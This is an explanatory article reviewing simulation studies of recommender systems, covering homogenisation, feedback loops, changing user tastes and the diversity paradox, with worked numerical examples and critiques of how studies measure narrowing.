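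They ran both versions ten times in each of two environments, a reconstruction of Chaney and colleagues' environment and one based on real MovieLens ratings. They measured homogenisation as the average Jaccard similarity between the items recommended to each pair of users. The version with feedback homogenised users more in the MovieLens environment, as expected, but less in the reconstruction of Chaney's.

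Feedback can therefore reduce homogenisation, even in the environment that researchers had used to show the opposite. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than the feedback loop. They measured what the system recommends, not what users consume, so their result doesn't contradict the original outright. But a rise in similarity after retraining isn't enough to show that feedback caused it.

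Krauth and colleagues also tested a remedy that gives more weight to responses the recommender was unlikely to collect. In the basic version, the weight is 1 divided by the probability that the system would recommend the item. If the system had a 50% chance of showing Ana a drama and a 5% chance of showing her a horror film, her drama rating gets a weight of 2 and her horror rating gets 20. This compensates for how rarely she sees horror. The method fails when a system never repeats an item, because the probability of showing it again is zero, so they adapted it to use data from earlier rounds.

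The correction made predictions more accurate in both environments. It reduced homogenisation in the MovieLens environment but increased it in the reconstruction of Chaney's, where its results followed those of the version trained on random data. Chaney and colleagues had found in a preliminary test that weighting could both reduce homogenisation and raise value, but this apparently also depends on the details of the simulation.

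### Different definitions and unshared code

Winecoff and colleagues see the pairing problem as one case of a wider problem. They compare four well-known simulations that define sameness differently. Chaney and colleagues measure the overlap between pairs of users. Masoud Mansoury and colleagues measure how far each user's interests move from where they started, and how far men's interests differ from women's. Jiang and colleagues simulate users whose tastes shift, while Guy Aridor and colleagues simulate users who learn from experience. Both mainly measure how each user changes over time.

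The Chaney and Mansoury simulations seem to show that the algorithm causes the problem, while the other two point more to users' own behaviour. The models differ in their assumptions about users, their measures, their items and their recommenders, so nobody can tell which difference explains the disagreement. Winecoff and colleagues want researchers to agree on a few core measures and report them in every study, alongside any new ones.

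Lucherini and colleagues also complain that researchers seldom share their code. Of the 15 simulation studies they surveyed, 12 didn't use any named simulation tool, and they concluded that the software for those 12 was developed independently. Working without the original code, which they deliberately didn't request, they took months to reproduce the main findings of Chaney's study and one other, and held meetings about the meaning of single sentences. For example, they couldn't tell whether a new item, once mixed into an agent's list, stayed there in later rounds. Such details changed the results considerably. Once the program was finished, all the experiments for the Chaney replication ran in under three hours on a laptop.

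In *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues still say they admire the original study, though they note that it describes a model and not a real platform.

### What a shared tool can fix

The group responded with T-RECS, an open-source Python package with ready-made users, items, recommenders and measures. A researcher can run a basic simulation in three lines of code and replace only the parts that matter for a particular question. The package stores users' actual preferences separately from the recommender's estimates of them, so anyone reading the code can see which a measure uses. It is still available on PyPI, the public repository for Python software.

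Researchers who share a simulation tool still have to decide which measure is right. T-RECS includes only a few measures because its designers expected researchers to write their own. Its main benefit is that two teams can change one part of a simulation and know that everything else is the same.

Lucherini and colleagues extended the Chaney simulation so that new items come from agents called creators instead of a fixed distribution. Each creator shifts towards the kinds of item users have just picked from its output. Creators began by making items of all kinds and gradually specialised under every recommender, including the random one, so personalisation wasn't necessary for each creator's output to narrow. They specialised more under the popularity and social recommenders.

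The extension also exposed a weakness in Jaccard similarity. Suppose Ana buys only from one creator and Ben only from another, and the two creators' items gradually become more alike. Ana and Ben now consume similar items but still have none in common, so their Jaccard similarity stays at 0.

Lucherini and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the average items that two users consume. They report that it rose above its level under ideal recommendations and interpret the rise as homogenisation. A greater distance would normally mean that users had become less alike, so either the description or the interpretation seems to be wrong. The group published its code, which is useful when a paper contains a discrepancy like this.

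Checking other people's work has since become more common in recommender research. RecSys, the field's main conference, opened a track for reproducibility papers in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, found that the track grew from two papers that year to 22 in 2025. They conclude that it has improved transparency and documentation, but that its papers still rely on a small set of datasets, algorithms and evaluation methods.

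### Variety within users and between users

Anwar and colleagues avoid the pairing problem by using variances. Their inter-user diversity covers all users at once, so there are no pairs to choose. Alongside the filter bubble effect, which is inter-user diversity divided by intra-user diversity, they define homogeneity as

1 / √(inter-user diversity² + intra-user diversity²).

If inter-user diversity is 4 and intra-user diversity is 1, the filter bubble effect is 4 and homogeneity is 1/√17, or about 0.24. If both diversities halve, the filter bubble effect is still 4, but homogeneity doubles to about 0.49. A community can thus become more homogeneous without any change in its filter bubble effect, so the two measures are not simply opposites.

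In Anwar and colleagues' simulation, an item has a quality and a position on a line of genres. Its value to an agent is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the agent's favourite genre. Agents have rough estimates of both, and the recommender gives them another clue, such as how many others have consumed the item. Agents learn how much to trust each clue by practising in ten communities. The main simulation starts with ten items and adds five per round. The team ran it 15 times for each recommender.

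Four of the seven original recommenders are baselines, which give agents no information, the true genre, the true quality, or both. The other three use past consumption. One shows how often all agents have consumed an item, another gives more weight to similar agents, and the third combines the two. Anwar and colleagues then added two recommenders, called "binned" and "skewed" in this table.

| Recommender | Variety between users, compared with no recommendations | Variety within users, compared with no recommendations |
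|---|---|---|
| True genre, with or without true quality | Higher | Lower |
| True quality only | Lower | Higher |
| Past consumption (all three) | Much lower | About the same |
| Binned | Lower | Much higher |
| Skewed | Higher | Higher |

Accurate information about genre, rather than learning from past behaviour, produced the strongest filter bubble. Agents told exactly what each item was like stayed closer to their favourite genre than agents told only which items were good.

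The "about the same" result for past consumption is an average of two opposite changes. Agents with mainstream tastes consumed a narrower range than they did without recommendations, because the recommender steered them towards popular items near the genre they already liked. Agents with unusual tastes consumed a wider range, because the recommender drew them away from their niche.

The binned recommender compares an item's popularity only with other items in its genre. If a jazz album has 30 plays, and jazz albums average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, it scores (30 − 20)/5 = 2. A pop album with 300 plays, in a genre that averages 280 with a standard deviation of 40, scores only 0.5. Users therefore hear about the most popular items in every genre, and an item gets no advantage from belonging to a popular genre.

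The skewed recommender multiplies an item's estimated quality by its distance from the mainstream and recommends the top quarter. It sends mainstream agents to niche items on both sides of the genre line, which widens their range but barely changes their average. Agents with unusual tastes stay near their favourites. When Anwar and colleagues weighted distance heavily enough, agents learned to ignore the recommendations.

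Both new recommenders increased variety, but agents got more value from the binned one. It gave them about as much value as the recommenders based on past consumption, because the items were of higher quality, even if they were further from the agents' favourite genres. The skewed recommender gave them about as much value as no recommendations at all.

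## Users who learn from experience and users whose tastes shift

The users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation know almost exactly what they will like, and their tastes never change. Two other models each drop one of these assumptions, so part of the narrowing comes from the users themselves. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) simulates users who find out what they like only by trying it. Jiang and colleagues simulate users whose liking for an item changes when they see it.

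Learning from experience and changing tastes can leave the same viewing record, and so can a narrower feed. Suppose thrillers made up a quarter of the films Ana watched in January and three-quarters of those she watched in June. Her feed may have offered fewer other films. She may have learned that thrillers are a safe choice, although she would enjoy other films just as much. Or she may have come to like thrillers more. A more varied feed would help in the first case, and might help in the second if it told her something about the other films. In the third, she would probably ignore it.

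### Expected value and uncertainty

In Aridor and colleagues' model, the value x that user i gets from item n has two parts:

x(i, n) = v(i, n) + β × v(n)

The common value v(n) is what people in general get from item n, and v(i, n) is how much user i's taste differs from that. β sets the weight of the common value. At β = 0, Ana can't use other people's opinions to predict what she will like. The simulations go up to β = 5, where users largely agree.

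Ana doesn't know the value of a film until she has watched it. Beforehand she has an expectation, and a variance that measures how unsure of it she is. She chooses the unseen film with the highest

expected value − ½ × γ × variance,

where γ is her risk aversion. At γ = 0 only the expected value counts. The higher γ is, the more she marks down films she is unsure about.

The films lie on a ring, with similar ones next to each other. After Ana watches her first film, she knows its value exactly and revises her beliefs about the films around it. If its value exceeded her expectation by y, her expectation for a film d steps away rises by ρ^d × y, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring films. Her variance for that film falls by a fraction ρ^(2d). If ρ is 0.5, her expectation rises by half of y for a neighbouring film and by a quarter of y for a film two steps away.

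### Staying nearby after a bad film

Aridor and colleagues explain the mechanism with four items, in this case films, arranged in a ring. Film 0 is between films 1 and 3 and opposite film 2. Ana expects a value of 0 from each, with a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.5. All four tie, so she picks film 0 arbitrarily.

Suppose she gets a value of 0.5 from it. She now expects 0.25 from films 1 and 3 and 0.125 from film 2. Her variance has fallen to 0.75 for the two neighbours but only to 0.9375 for film 2. The neighbours look better and less risky, so she stays nearby however risk-averse she is.

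Suppose instead that film 0 was a disappointment, with a value of −0.5. She now expects −0.25 from the neighbours and −0.125 from film 2. The variances are the same as before, because a bad film tells her as much about its neighbours as a good one. Film 2 has the better expected value and the neighbours have the lower risk. She still stays nearby if

−0.25 − ½γ × 0.75 > −0.125 − ½γ × 0.9375,

which works out to γ > 4/3.

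| Value of film 0 | Risk aversion γ | Score of films 1 and 3 | Score of film 2 | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.13 | −0.34 | Nearby |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.63 | −0.59 | Opposite |
| −0.5 | 2 | −1.00 | −1.06 | Nearby |

The worse the film, the more risk-averse a user would have to be to stay in the neighbourhood. With these settings, a user with γ = 0 moves away after any disappointment, so there is a 50% chance that she will leave the neighbourhood after her first film. The chance is 35% at γ = 1 and 3% at γ = 5, the highest value in the simulations.

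The threshold of 4/3 also depends on the tiny catalogue. On a long ring, Ana could choose a film so far from film 0 that she can infer nothing about it from film 0. That film would have an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1, and the same comparison would give a threshold of 2.

### Twenty choices among 200 items

In the full simulation, each user makes 20 choices from 200 items and never consumes an item twice. Aridor and colleagues ran 100 populations of 100 users for each of 900 combinations of β, γ, ρ and the spread of values. Catalogues of 100 and 500 items gave similar results.

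The simulation compares three levels of information. With no recommendation, users have only their own beliefs and experience. With recommendation, they also get the exact common value of every item, which the program combines with what they already believe. With an oracle, they get the exact total value of every item to them.

The simulation measures narrowing by the distance on the ring between consecutive choices. Two items picked at random from a ring of 200 are about 50 steps apart on average. When ρ was 0, so that similar items had unrelated values, the distance stayed steady and was the same at all three levels of information.

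When similar items had similar values, users without recommendations narrowed the most. Their successive choices grew closer together over time, especially when item values were more strongly correlated or users were more risk-averse. Users with an oracle also chose fairly similar items, because good items were clustered, but the distance between their successive choices grew over time. Users with recommendations fell in between. The narrowing without recommendations would explain why Tien Nguyen and colleagues found that MovieLens users narrowed even when they didn't follow the site's recommendations.

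Recommendation therefore widened each user's range but also made users more alike. Aridor and colleagues averaged the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of users, which avoids the dispute about whom to pair. Similarity was lowest without recommendations, higher under the oracle and highest with recommendations, so recommendation made users more alike than their tastes justified.

The recommender passes on only the part of an item's value that everyone shares. Suppose β is 1, and a concert film has a common value of 0.5 and a blockbuster 1.5. Ana's own taste adds 1 to the concert film and takes 1 off the blockbuster, so the concert film would be worth 1.5 to her and the blockbuster 0.5. If she doesn't know this yet, she will follow the recommender's information and choose the blockbuster, like everyone else, whereas an oracle would have sent her to the concert film.

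Users still got more value with recommendations than without. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, users lost value as they grew more alike, but that loss was relative to ideal recommendations, not to having none. The gain from recommendations shrank as ρ rose, because users could then learn more from their own experience.

Among users with no risk aversion and no recommendations, those who consumed the most varied items tended to get the least value. They had moved around the ring because one item after another disappointed them, while luckier users had found a part of the ring they liked and stayed there.

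### A recommender with nothing to learn

Aridor and colleagues' recommender has the exact common value of every item from the start. It doesn't estimate anything from clicks, so Ana's choices can't make it less accurate, and she can choose any of the 200 items in every round. The model therefore contains neither the feedback loop nor the cut-off that Pariser worried about. It can show that users may narrow without any filter, so researchers who don't measure a baseline could wrongly attribute that narrowing to a filter. Testing whether a filter that learns from clicks would widen anyone's range would require a different model.

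Anwar and colleagues' results suggest that the widening depends on this assumption. Their agents became more alike both with a recommender that supplied items' true quality and with one that relied on past consumption, but only the first widened the average agent's range.

Two of the researchers who developed the model also tested its assumptions in a six-month experiment with about 1,000 MovieLens users, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022). For each user, the team took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three matched groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. Films from the second appeared only in a survey that asked users what rating they expected to give and how sure they were. The third group was a control.

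When the researchers had used a film or one of its close matches, users went on to watch about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey-only films and 3.2% of the films in the recommendation group. Drawing attention to a film had a much smaller effect than recommending it, which suggests that a recommendation carries information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the same work, reports that the effect is strongest among less experienced users.

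The survey supports how the model represents users. Respondents were less likely to watch films they felt unsure about, and they felt surer about films similar to ones they had already watched. These are correlations, but the model's ring and risk aversion would produce both.

There is less support for the model's assumption that a recommendation removes all uncertainty about an item's common value. On MovieLens, recommendations had no average effect on users' uncertainty. Even for the films that users were least sure about, uncertainty fell by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true effect may be larger, because users whom a recommendation persuaded to watch the film dropped out of this comparison. Reading a film's details page had a clearer effect, and recommendations led more users to open that page. But the simulated recommender is far more informative than the real one, so the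 widening in the simulation is probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. MovieLens is also non-commercial and has no reason to mislead users. A platform that profits from particular films could use the same trust to steer people towards them.

The simulated recommender also needs data on each user's beliefs, which platforms don't normally record. Aridor and colleagues urged platforms to start recording them, and *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) now provides public data on users' expected ratings, how certain they were and what the site recommended to them. A modeller could use this data instead of inventing beliefs.

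The assumption that users never look ahead may matter as much. Ana always takes the film that looks best now and never tries one just to learn whether she likes that kind. In the laboratory study *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, uncertainty was the best predictor of which option people explored, and simulated agents that sought out uncertainty reproduced their behaviour. Someone who expects to use a film service for years has a reason to experiment early, and would probably narrow their viewing less than Aridor's users do.

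### Interest that changes with each showing

Ana's beliefs change in Aridor's model but her taste doesn't, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' model the user's taste changes. Jiang and colleagues call this the "echo chamber" effect and use "filter bubble" only for the system's limited selection, so an echo chamber by their definition needs only one person.

A number μ describes the user's interest in each item. Positive numbers mean that she is interested and negative ones that she isn't. When the system shows her the item, she clicks on it with probability

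1 / (1 + e^(−μ)).

An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, 1 gives 73% and 5 gives 99.3%. Her interest then changes by a fixed amount δ, which differs between items:

new μ = μ + δ after a click, or μ − δ if she doesn't click.

Suppose Ana's interest in football is 1 and δ is 0.01. She clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises her interest by 0.73 × 0.01 − 0.27 × 0.01 = 0.0046 on average. As her interest rises, she becomes more likely to click, so it rises faster. After about 490 showings her interest would be around 5, and she would click almost every time. If she had started at −1, her interest would have fallen just as fast.

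When a user's interest in football is near 0, chance determines whether it rises or falls. A user with an interest of 0.1 clicks 52.5% of the time. If the system keeps showing her football, the formula gives an 84% chance that her interest will rise without limit and a 16% chance that it will fall without limit, so two users with identical tastes can end up at opposite extremes.

### The conditions for a degenerate feedback loop

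Jiang and colleagues call a feedback loop degenerate if the user's interest moves arbitrarily far from where it started. In the weak form, interest may keep coming back, but there is no limit to how far it strays. In the strong form, interest eventually moves past any given distance from its starting point and stays beyond it.

They prove that weak degeneracy occurs under mild conditions if the system shows an item endlessly. The user's interest must always have a chance of rising further when it is above a certain level, and of falling further when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy needs two more conditions. A single showing can't change interest by more than a fixed limit. The average change per showing must also be upwards by at least some fixed amount once interest is high enough, and downwards by at least some fixed amount once it is low enough.

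Ana's interest in football meets all of these conditions, but some items in the simulation don't. The program draws δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so it is negative for about half of the items. For those, a click lowers interest and a refusal raises it, as if the user tired of what she has and missed what she doesn't. High interest leads to clicks, which pull it back down. With δ = −0.01, her interest would stay within about 0.2 of zero 95% of the time.

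Jiang and colleagues write that interest diverges for every item in the experiment, which isn't true of this half. Their main result still holds, because the recommenders end up showing mostly items with a positive δ. But the items with a negative δ also meet the conditions for weak degeneracy. In principle, Ana's interest in one of them will eventually exceed any level, though reaching even 1 would take longer than any simulation could run. Weak degeneracy is therefore no evidence that a user's taste will change noticeably.

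### Five recommenders and the same five items

The main experiment has one user, 100 items and 5,000 steps, with five items on show in each step. The user's starting interests lie between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues ran it 30 times with each of five recommenders:

- Random selection ignores the user.
- The "oracle" ranks items by the user's true current interest.
- The "optimal oracle" ranks items by δ, so it picks those with the strongest reinforcement.
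- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, ranks items by their click rate plus a bonus for those it has seldom shown. It shows every new item once before repeating any.
- Thompson sampling ranks items by randomly drawn click rates.

Interests moved fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random selection. Random selection shows each item only once every 20 steps on average, but it still moves interests. Its long-run speed is about a tenth of the optimal oracle's, by a rough calculation from the settings.

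The optimal oracle chooses items by how fast the user's interest in them changes, whether it rises or falls, so it isn't optimal for the user despite its name. If one of its five items starts with an interest of −0.5, the oracle will probably keep showing it as the user comes to dislike it more and more. In the experiment, some interests rose and others fell under this recommender.

Every recommender except random selection would narrow what Ana sees to five items even if her tastes never changed. An oracle would show her the same top five from the first step, and a recommender that learned from clicks would do so once it had identified her favourites. In the model, she tires of a favourite only if its δ is negative, and items can repeat forever. The rule for changing tastes influences which five items she ends up seeing and how strongly she comes to feel about them. A comparison run with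 δ = 0 would have separated the narrowing from the effects of changing tastes.

The experiment contains a feedback loop, since UCB and Thompson sampling learn only from clicks. But interests moved faster under the two oracles, which don't learn anything, so errors in the relevance model and retraining on biased data can't be what drives interest to extremes here. An accurate recommender makes the problem worse because it finds the self-reinforcing items sooner. This is almost the reverse of the confounding problem, in which a recommender does harm by misestimating people's preferences.

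### Exploration and a growing pool of items

Jiang and colleagues tested two ways to slow the drift. One is to explore more by showing items other than the current favourites. When they added random noise to the oracle's ranking, a little noise sped up the drift, because it sometimes brought up items with stronger reinforcement than the initial favourites that the plain oracle tends to keep showing. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

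A larger catalogue helped the recommenders that explore. UCB has to show every item once, which takes 2,000 steps with 10,000 items shown five at a time. The two oracles got worse, because a larger catalogue was more likely to contain items with very strong reinforcement.

The other remedy is to keep adding items. If the catalogue is finite, at least one item must appear endlessly, and a user's interest in that item can drift to an extreme. To show no item more than ten times, a system that shows five items per step needs a new item every two steps. Jiang and colleagues let a catalogue of 100 items grow over 10,000 steps, either slowly, to 600 items, or steadily by five per step, to about 50,000. Random selection stopped the drift even with slow growth, and UCB nearly did. Thompson sampling needed steady growth to stop it. Under the oracles, interests drifted at either rate.

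Jiang and colleagues conclude that continuous random exploration and steadily adding new items work best, but these remedies may greatly reduce how many recommendations the user clicks on. With five new items per step and five places to fill, UCB always has items it hasn't shown, so it never repeats an item or uses what it has learned, and the user effectively has no personalised feed. The experiment measured how far interests moved but not how many recommendations the user still clicked on, so it doesn't show how large the reduction would be.

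The second remedy also depends on what counts as an item. In their model, an item can be a whole category, such as football. A news site can publish new football articles every day, but it can't invent new subjects at that rate. If each article raises Ana's interest in football as a whole, a growing supply of articles won't stop the drift. The model can't show this because it treats interest in each item as independent of the others. Aridor's model does link similar items, which it arranges in a ring.

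Exploration remains a standard proposal. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends it when a system is uncertain what a user will engage with, because showing varied items then helps the system learn as well as giving neglected items a fairer chance. This argument holds whether or not users' tastes change.

### Other rules for changing taste

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, object that unlimited interest in one kind of content isn't plausible. Jiang and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, since their results also hold if interest has upper and lower limits, in which case "degenerate" means that interest keeps approaching one of them. But the user still ends up clicking on the same few items nearly every time, which Curmei and colleagues think real people are unlikely to do.

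They propose three rules based on well-known psychological effects, all of which keep tastes within bounds. Under mere exposure, people come to like what they see often, whether or not they click on it. Taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each item shown. Suppose Ana's taste for football is 0.2, the football item is at 1 and the fraction is a tenth. Her taste moves to 0.28, then to 0.35, and keeps approaching 1 without passing it. Under hedonic adaptation, taste drifts back to a personal baseline whatever she sees. If her baseline is 0.2 and both effects act together, her taste settles at 0.93 when the pull to baseline is a tenth as strong as mere exposure, and at 0.6 when the two are equally strong. Under operant conditioning, her taste moves towards items that are better than she has come to expect and away from those that are worse, and her interest can swing back and forth.

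The rules make different predictions even for a single event. If the feed shows Ana a football video and she doesn't click, her interest falls under Jiang's rule when δ is positive, rises under mere exposure and drifts towards the baseline under hedonic adaptation. The laboratory evidence doesn't show which rule is right. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra look at a product's shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the ten-second and one-minute marks. Neither experiment resembles months of using a feed, and Curmei and colleagues didn't fit their own rules to platform data.

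Users may also resist the system's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that what they consume influences them. These users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less of what the system recommends, and still get some benefit from the platform. The user in Jiang's model can't do this because she chooses only whether to click.

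### Telling changed taste from a changed feed

A platform infers users' tastes from their clicks, so it is easy to mistake a change in its estimates for a change in the tastes themselves. Masoud Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) that the preference shift they measure is a change in how the system represents users' preferences, not in what users intrinsically like.

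Greater variety can be misleading too. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender "with momentum", which shows only items that lie in the direction its estimate of the user's taste has just moved. Under the mere-exposure rule, this keeps pushing her taste around the range of possible items. She gives higher ratings and consumes a wider variety than she would with an ordinary recommender, so the momentum recommender does better on both engagement and entropy. But it is designed to do this by changing what she likes, and it does worse than the ordinary recommender when tastes are fixed. Someone who measured only the variety of her feed would conclude that the recommender had cured a filter bubble.

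The same difficulty arises with real users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It stopped the boost for each user once one of these videos had appeared in their feed. In the group with the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign.

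Under Jiang's rule, this would look like a taste for celebrities that had begun to reinforce itself. In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the users' tastes stayed the same, but the relevance model had underestimated how much some of them liked celebrity videos. It therefore rarely showed them any and collected too little data to correct itself. The boost produced the missing data, the model updated its estimates, and the feed changed.

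Because the platform assigned users to groups at random, the boost must have caused the difference in use. Random assignment alone can't show whether the system learned what users already liked, as Luo and colleagues argue, or users discovered it for themselves, as in Aridor's model. Luo and colleagues support their explanation with evidence on which kinds of video gained space in the feed and which users responded most. Their explanation also fits the fact that each user got at most one boosted video. With Jiang's largest δ, one click would raise the chance of the next click by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

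## Real purchase and listening histories extended by simulation

Most of the simulations described so far use invented tastes. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi and colleagues start from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm, and simulate what they would have bought or played over the next two years. Users who relied more on recommendations often ended up with more evenly spread consumption than those who relied less, but within every run, individual consumption became less even over time. They conclude that the feedback loop steadily narrows what individuals consume, although consumption also became less even over time for simulated users who never followed a recommendation.

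### From real months to simulated ones

The Amazon records come from US volunteers who shared their purchase histories for 2018 to 2020, and the Last.fm records cover 2006 to 2008. Barlacchi and colleagues kept only users who were active in at least three months of each year. Their examples, such as coffee, suggest that each of the 1,448 Amazon items is a whole product category, so the data would not show someone switching from one brand of coffee to ten. The Last.fm items are 9,254 artists.

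The recommender is trained, tuned and tested on the first six months of real data. From the seventh month on, the program replaces each real purchase with a simulated one. Each simulated user buys as many items each day as the real user did, but the program chooses which ones. The recommender retrains at the end of every month.

The recommender offers each user a list of 20 items, and users are more likely to choose items with higher scores. At an adoption rate of 0.2, a user makes about one purchase in five from the list and chooses the rest independently. Barlacchi and colleagues tested rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each configuration five times.

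### Choosing without a recommender

When Ana chooses independently, the program first draws up a set of candidates. It takes 40% from the items most popular with all users that month, 40% from the items she has bought most often herself, and 20% at random from items she has never bought. It then gives each candidate i a utility,

V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise,

where c is her average number of purchases, G is the Gini coefficient of her own purchases, s is the item's total sales so far and λ sets a small bonus for rare items. Her probability of choosing an item is proportional to e^(V/τ). The lower τ is, the more strictly she follows the utilities. Each user has their own τ, which Barlacchi and colleagues estimate from how quickly that person took up new items in the real data.

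Suppose people have bought coffee 999 times and lampshades nine times, and τ is 1. Without the noise and the rarity bonus, Ana is (1,000/10)^G times as likely to choose coffee as lampshades. That is about 2.5 times if G is 0.2 and ten times if G is 0.5.

The rule does not account for how well an item suits Ana, because c is the same for every candidate and cancels out. Her tastes affect her choices almost entirely through the candidates from her own past. The rule also creates its own feedback loop. Items she has bought often return as candidates, and as her purchases become less even, G rises and her choices shift further towards popular items.

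### Eight recommenders

Six of the recommenders are collaborative filters. The other two, DeepFM and DCN-V2, also use facts about users and items, such as a customer's age. The last column shows how much of the Amazon catalogue each one recommended in tests on the real data, before any simulated purchase.

| Recommender | How it works | Share of the catalogue recommended |
|---|---|---|
| SGL | Learns from a network of users and items by comparing altered copies of it | 71% |
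| ItemKNN | Finds items that tend to have the same buyers as the user's earlier purchases | 61% |
| DeepFM | Combines pairs of facts, and uses a neural network for more complex patterns | 56% |
| NeuMF | Adds a neural network to matrix factorisation | 41% |
| NGCF | Passes information along the links between users and items | 39% |
| BPR | Trains matrix factorisation to rank items the user has bought above the others | 7% |
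| DCN-V2 | Multiplies facts together in a limited number of steps, alongside a neural network | 4% |
| SpectralCF | Looks for large-scale patterns in the network of users and items | 2% |

No recommender was the most accurate on both datasets. SGL ranked items best on Amazon and BPR on Last.fm.

### The diversity paradox

The diversity paradox is the finding that recommendations can make each person's consumption more varied but the community's less varied. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, illustrates it with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads all four to consume A and B, each user consumes two items instead of one, but the number of different items consumed across the community falls from four to two. The collective Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally demand is spread over the catalogue,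 rises from 0 to 0.5.

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) describes an early simulation with 50 consumers and 50 products placed on a map of tastes. Consumers knew only some of the products, and a recommendation made them aware of a new one and more likely to buy it. With a standard collaborative filter, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.72 to 0.81 and the average consumer bought 1.47 different products instead of 1.67, so variety fell both collectively and individually. The paradox appeared when the filter marked down products that were popular with everyone. The average consumer then bought 1.83 different products, but the collective Gini coefficient still rose slightly, to 0.74.

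Experiments on real users have produced conflicting results. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found that collaborative filters concentrated a large retailer's total sales, while the variety of what individuals bought could increase. Holtz and colleagues found that, compared with lists of popular podcasts, personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify made individuals' listening less varied but the community's more varied.

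### Two readings of the same runs

An earlier version of the work, from October 2025, used only Amazon data, with 2,191 users and a partly different set of recommenders. In it, Barlacchi and colleagues reported the paradox for most of the recommenders they tested. Going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%, which they took as an increase in individual diversity, while collective diversity usually fell.

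In the 2026 version, which uses both datasets, Barlacchi and colleagues found a similar result after 24 simulated months. On Last.fm, the individual Gini coefficient fell sharply as adoption rose under every recommender, and it fell most under ItemKNN. On Amazon, the changes were mild. Some recommenders lowered the coefficient steadily, while others raised it slightly at moderate adoption rates and lowered it again at higher ones.

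Barlacchi and colleagues then followed each run from month to month. The individual Gini coefficient rose throughout, at every adoption rate and on both datasets. At higher adoption rates, it started lower but rose similarly. They therefore call the gain in individual diversity "illusory" and argue that the paradox comes largely from comparing only the ends of the runs.

The following invented figures show how both readings can be correct.

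| Adoption rate | Individual Gini after 1 month | Individual Gini after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

In the last column, consumption is more even with adoption than without it. From left to right, unevenness rises by 0.10 in both rows, so the recommender has not added to the rise.

### The fall in diversity at zero adoption

Barlacchi and colleagues' measure of individual diversity also falls at an adoption rate of zero, when there is no feedback loop between users and the recommender. They still attribute the fall to the feedback loop.

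The recommender's contribution to the fall is the difference between the trend at a given adoption rate and the trend at zero adoption. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the trends as similar at every rate, so that contribution must be small, and it could be negative in some runs. They present the trends in graphs without numerical values, and the curves for Last.fm vary somewhat more than those for Amazon, so the recommender could have a modest effect on Last.fm.

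One cause of the fall may be the rule for independent choices, which keeps bringing back a user's old favourites. The fall also occurs at full adoption, when nobody uses the rule, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that users' histories keep growing. In the published pseudo-code, the program adds every simulated purchase to the six months of real data and never removes any, although it does drop older simulated months from the recommender's training data after the first year. The individual Gini coefficient is therefore calculated from seven months of purchases after the first simulated month and from 30 months after the 24th.

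### Evenness and breadth

A longer history can raise the individual Gini coefficient even if the user's habits stay the same, because the coefficient measures only how evenly purchases are spread over the items the user has bought. The calculations below aren't in the paper.

Suppose Ana has bought coffee five times and tea five times. Her counts are (5, 5) and her Gini coefficient is 0. She then buys a lampshade, which makes her counts (5, 5, 1). The differences between all ordered pairs of counts add up to 16, and the average count is 11/3, so her Gini coefficient is

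16 / (2 × 3² × 11/3) = 16/66 ≈ 0.24.

Ana has tried something new, and the measure records a loss of diversity.

Now suppose that Ben makes two purchases every month, one of coffee and one from a category he has never tried before.

| End of month | Coffee purchases | Other categories, one purchase each | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.36 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.47 |

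Over months 6 to 30, the period the simulation covers, Ben's Gini coefficient rises from 0.36 to 0.47, even though his habits never change and he explores something new every month. The rise is fast at first and then levels off, as Barlacchi and colleagues also report for Last.fm. The trend alone is therefore no evidence of narrowing. Ben's example doesn't show that the measure produces the whole trend, however, because their simulated users don't behave exactly like him.

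Barlacchi and colleagues observed that users' purchases become less evenly spread over the items they have consumed. They write that the loop "progressively narrows individuals' consumption set", but that set can't shrink in a history that only grows.

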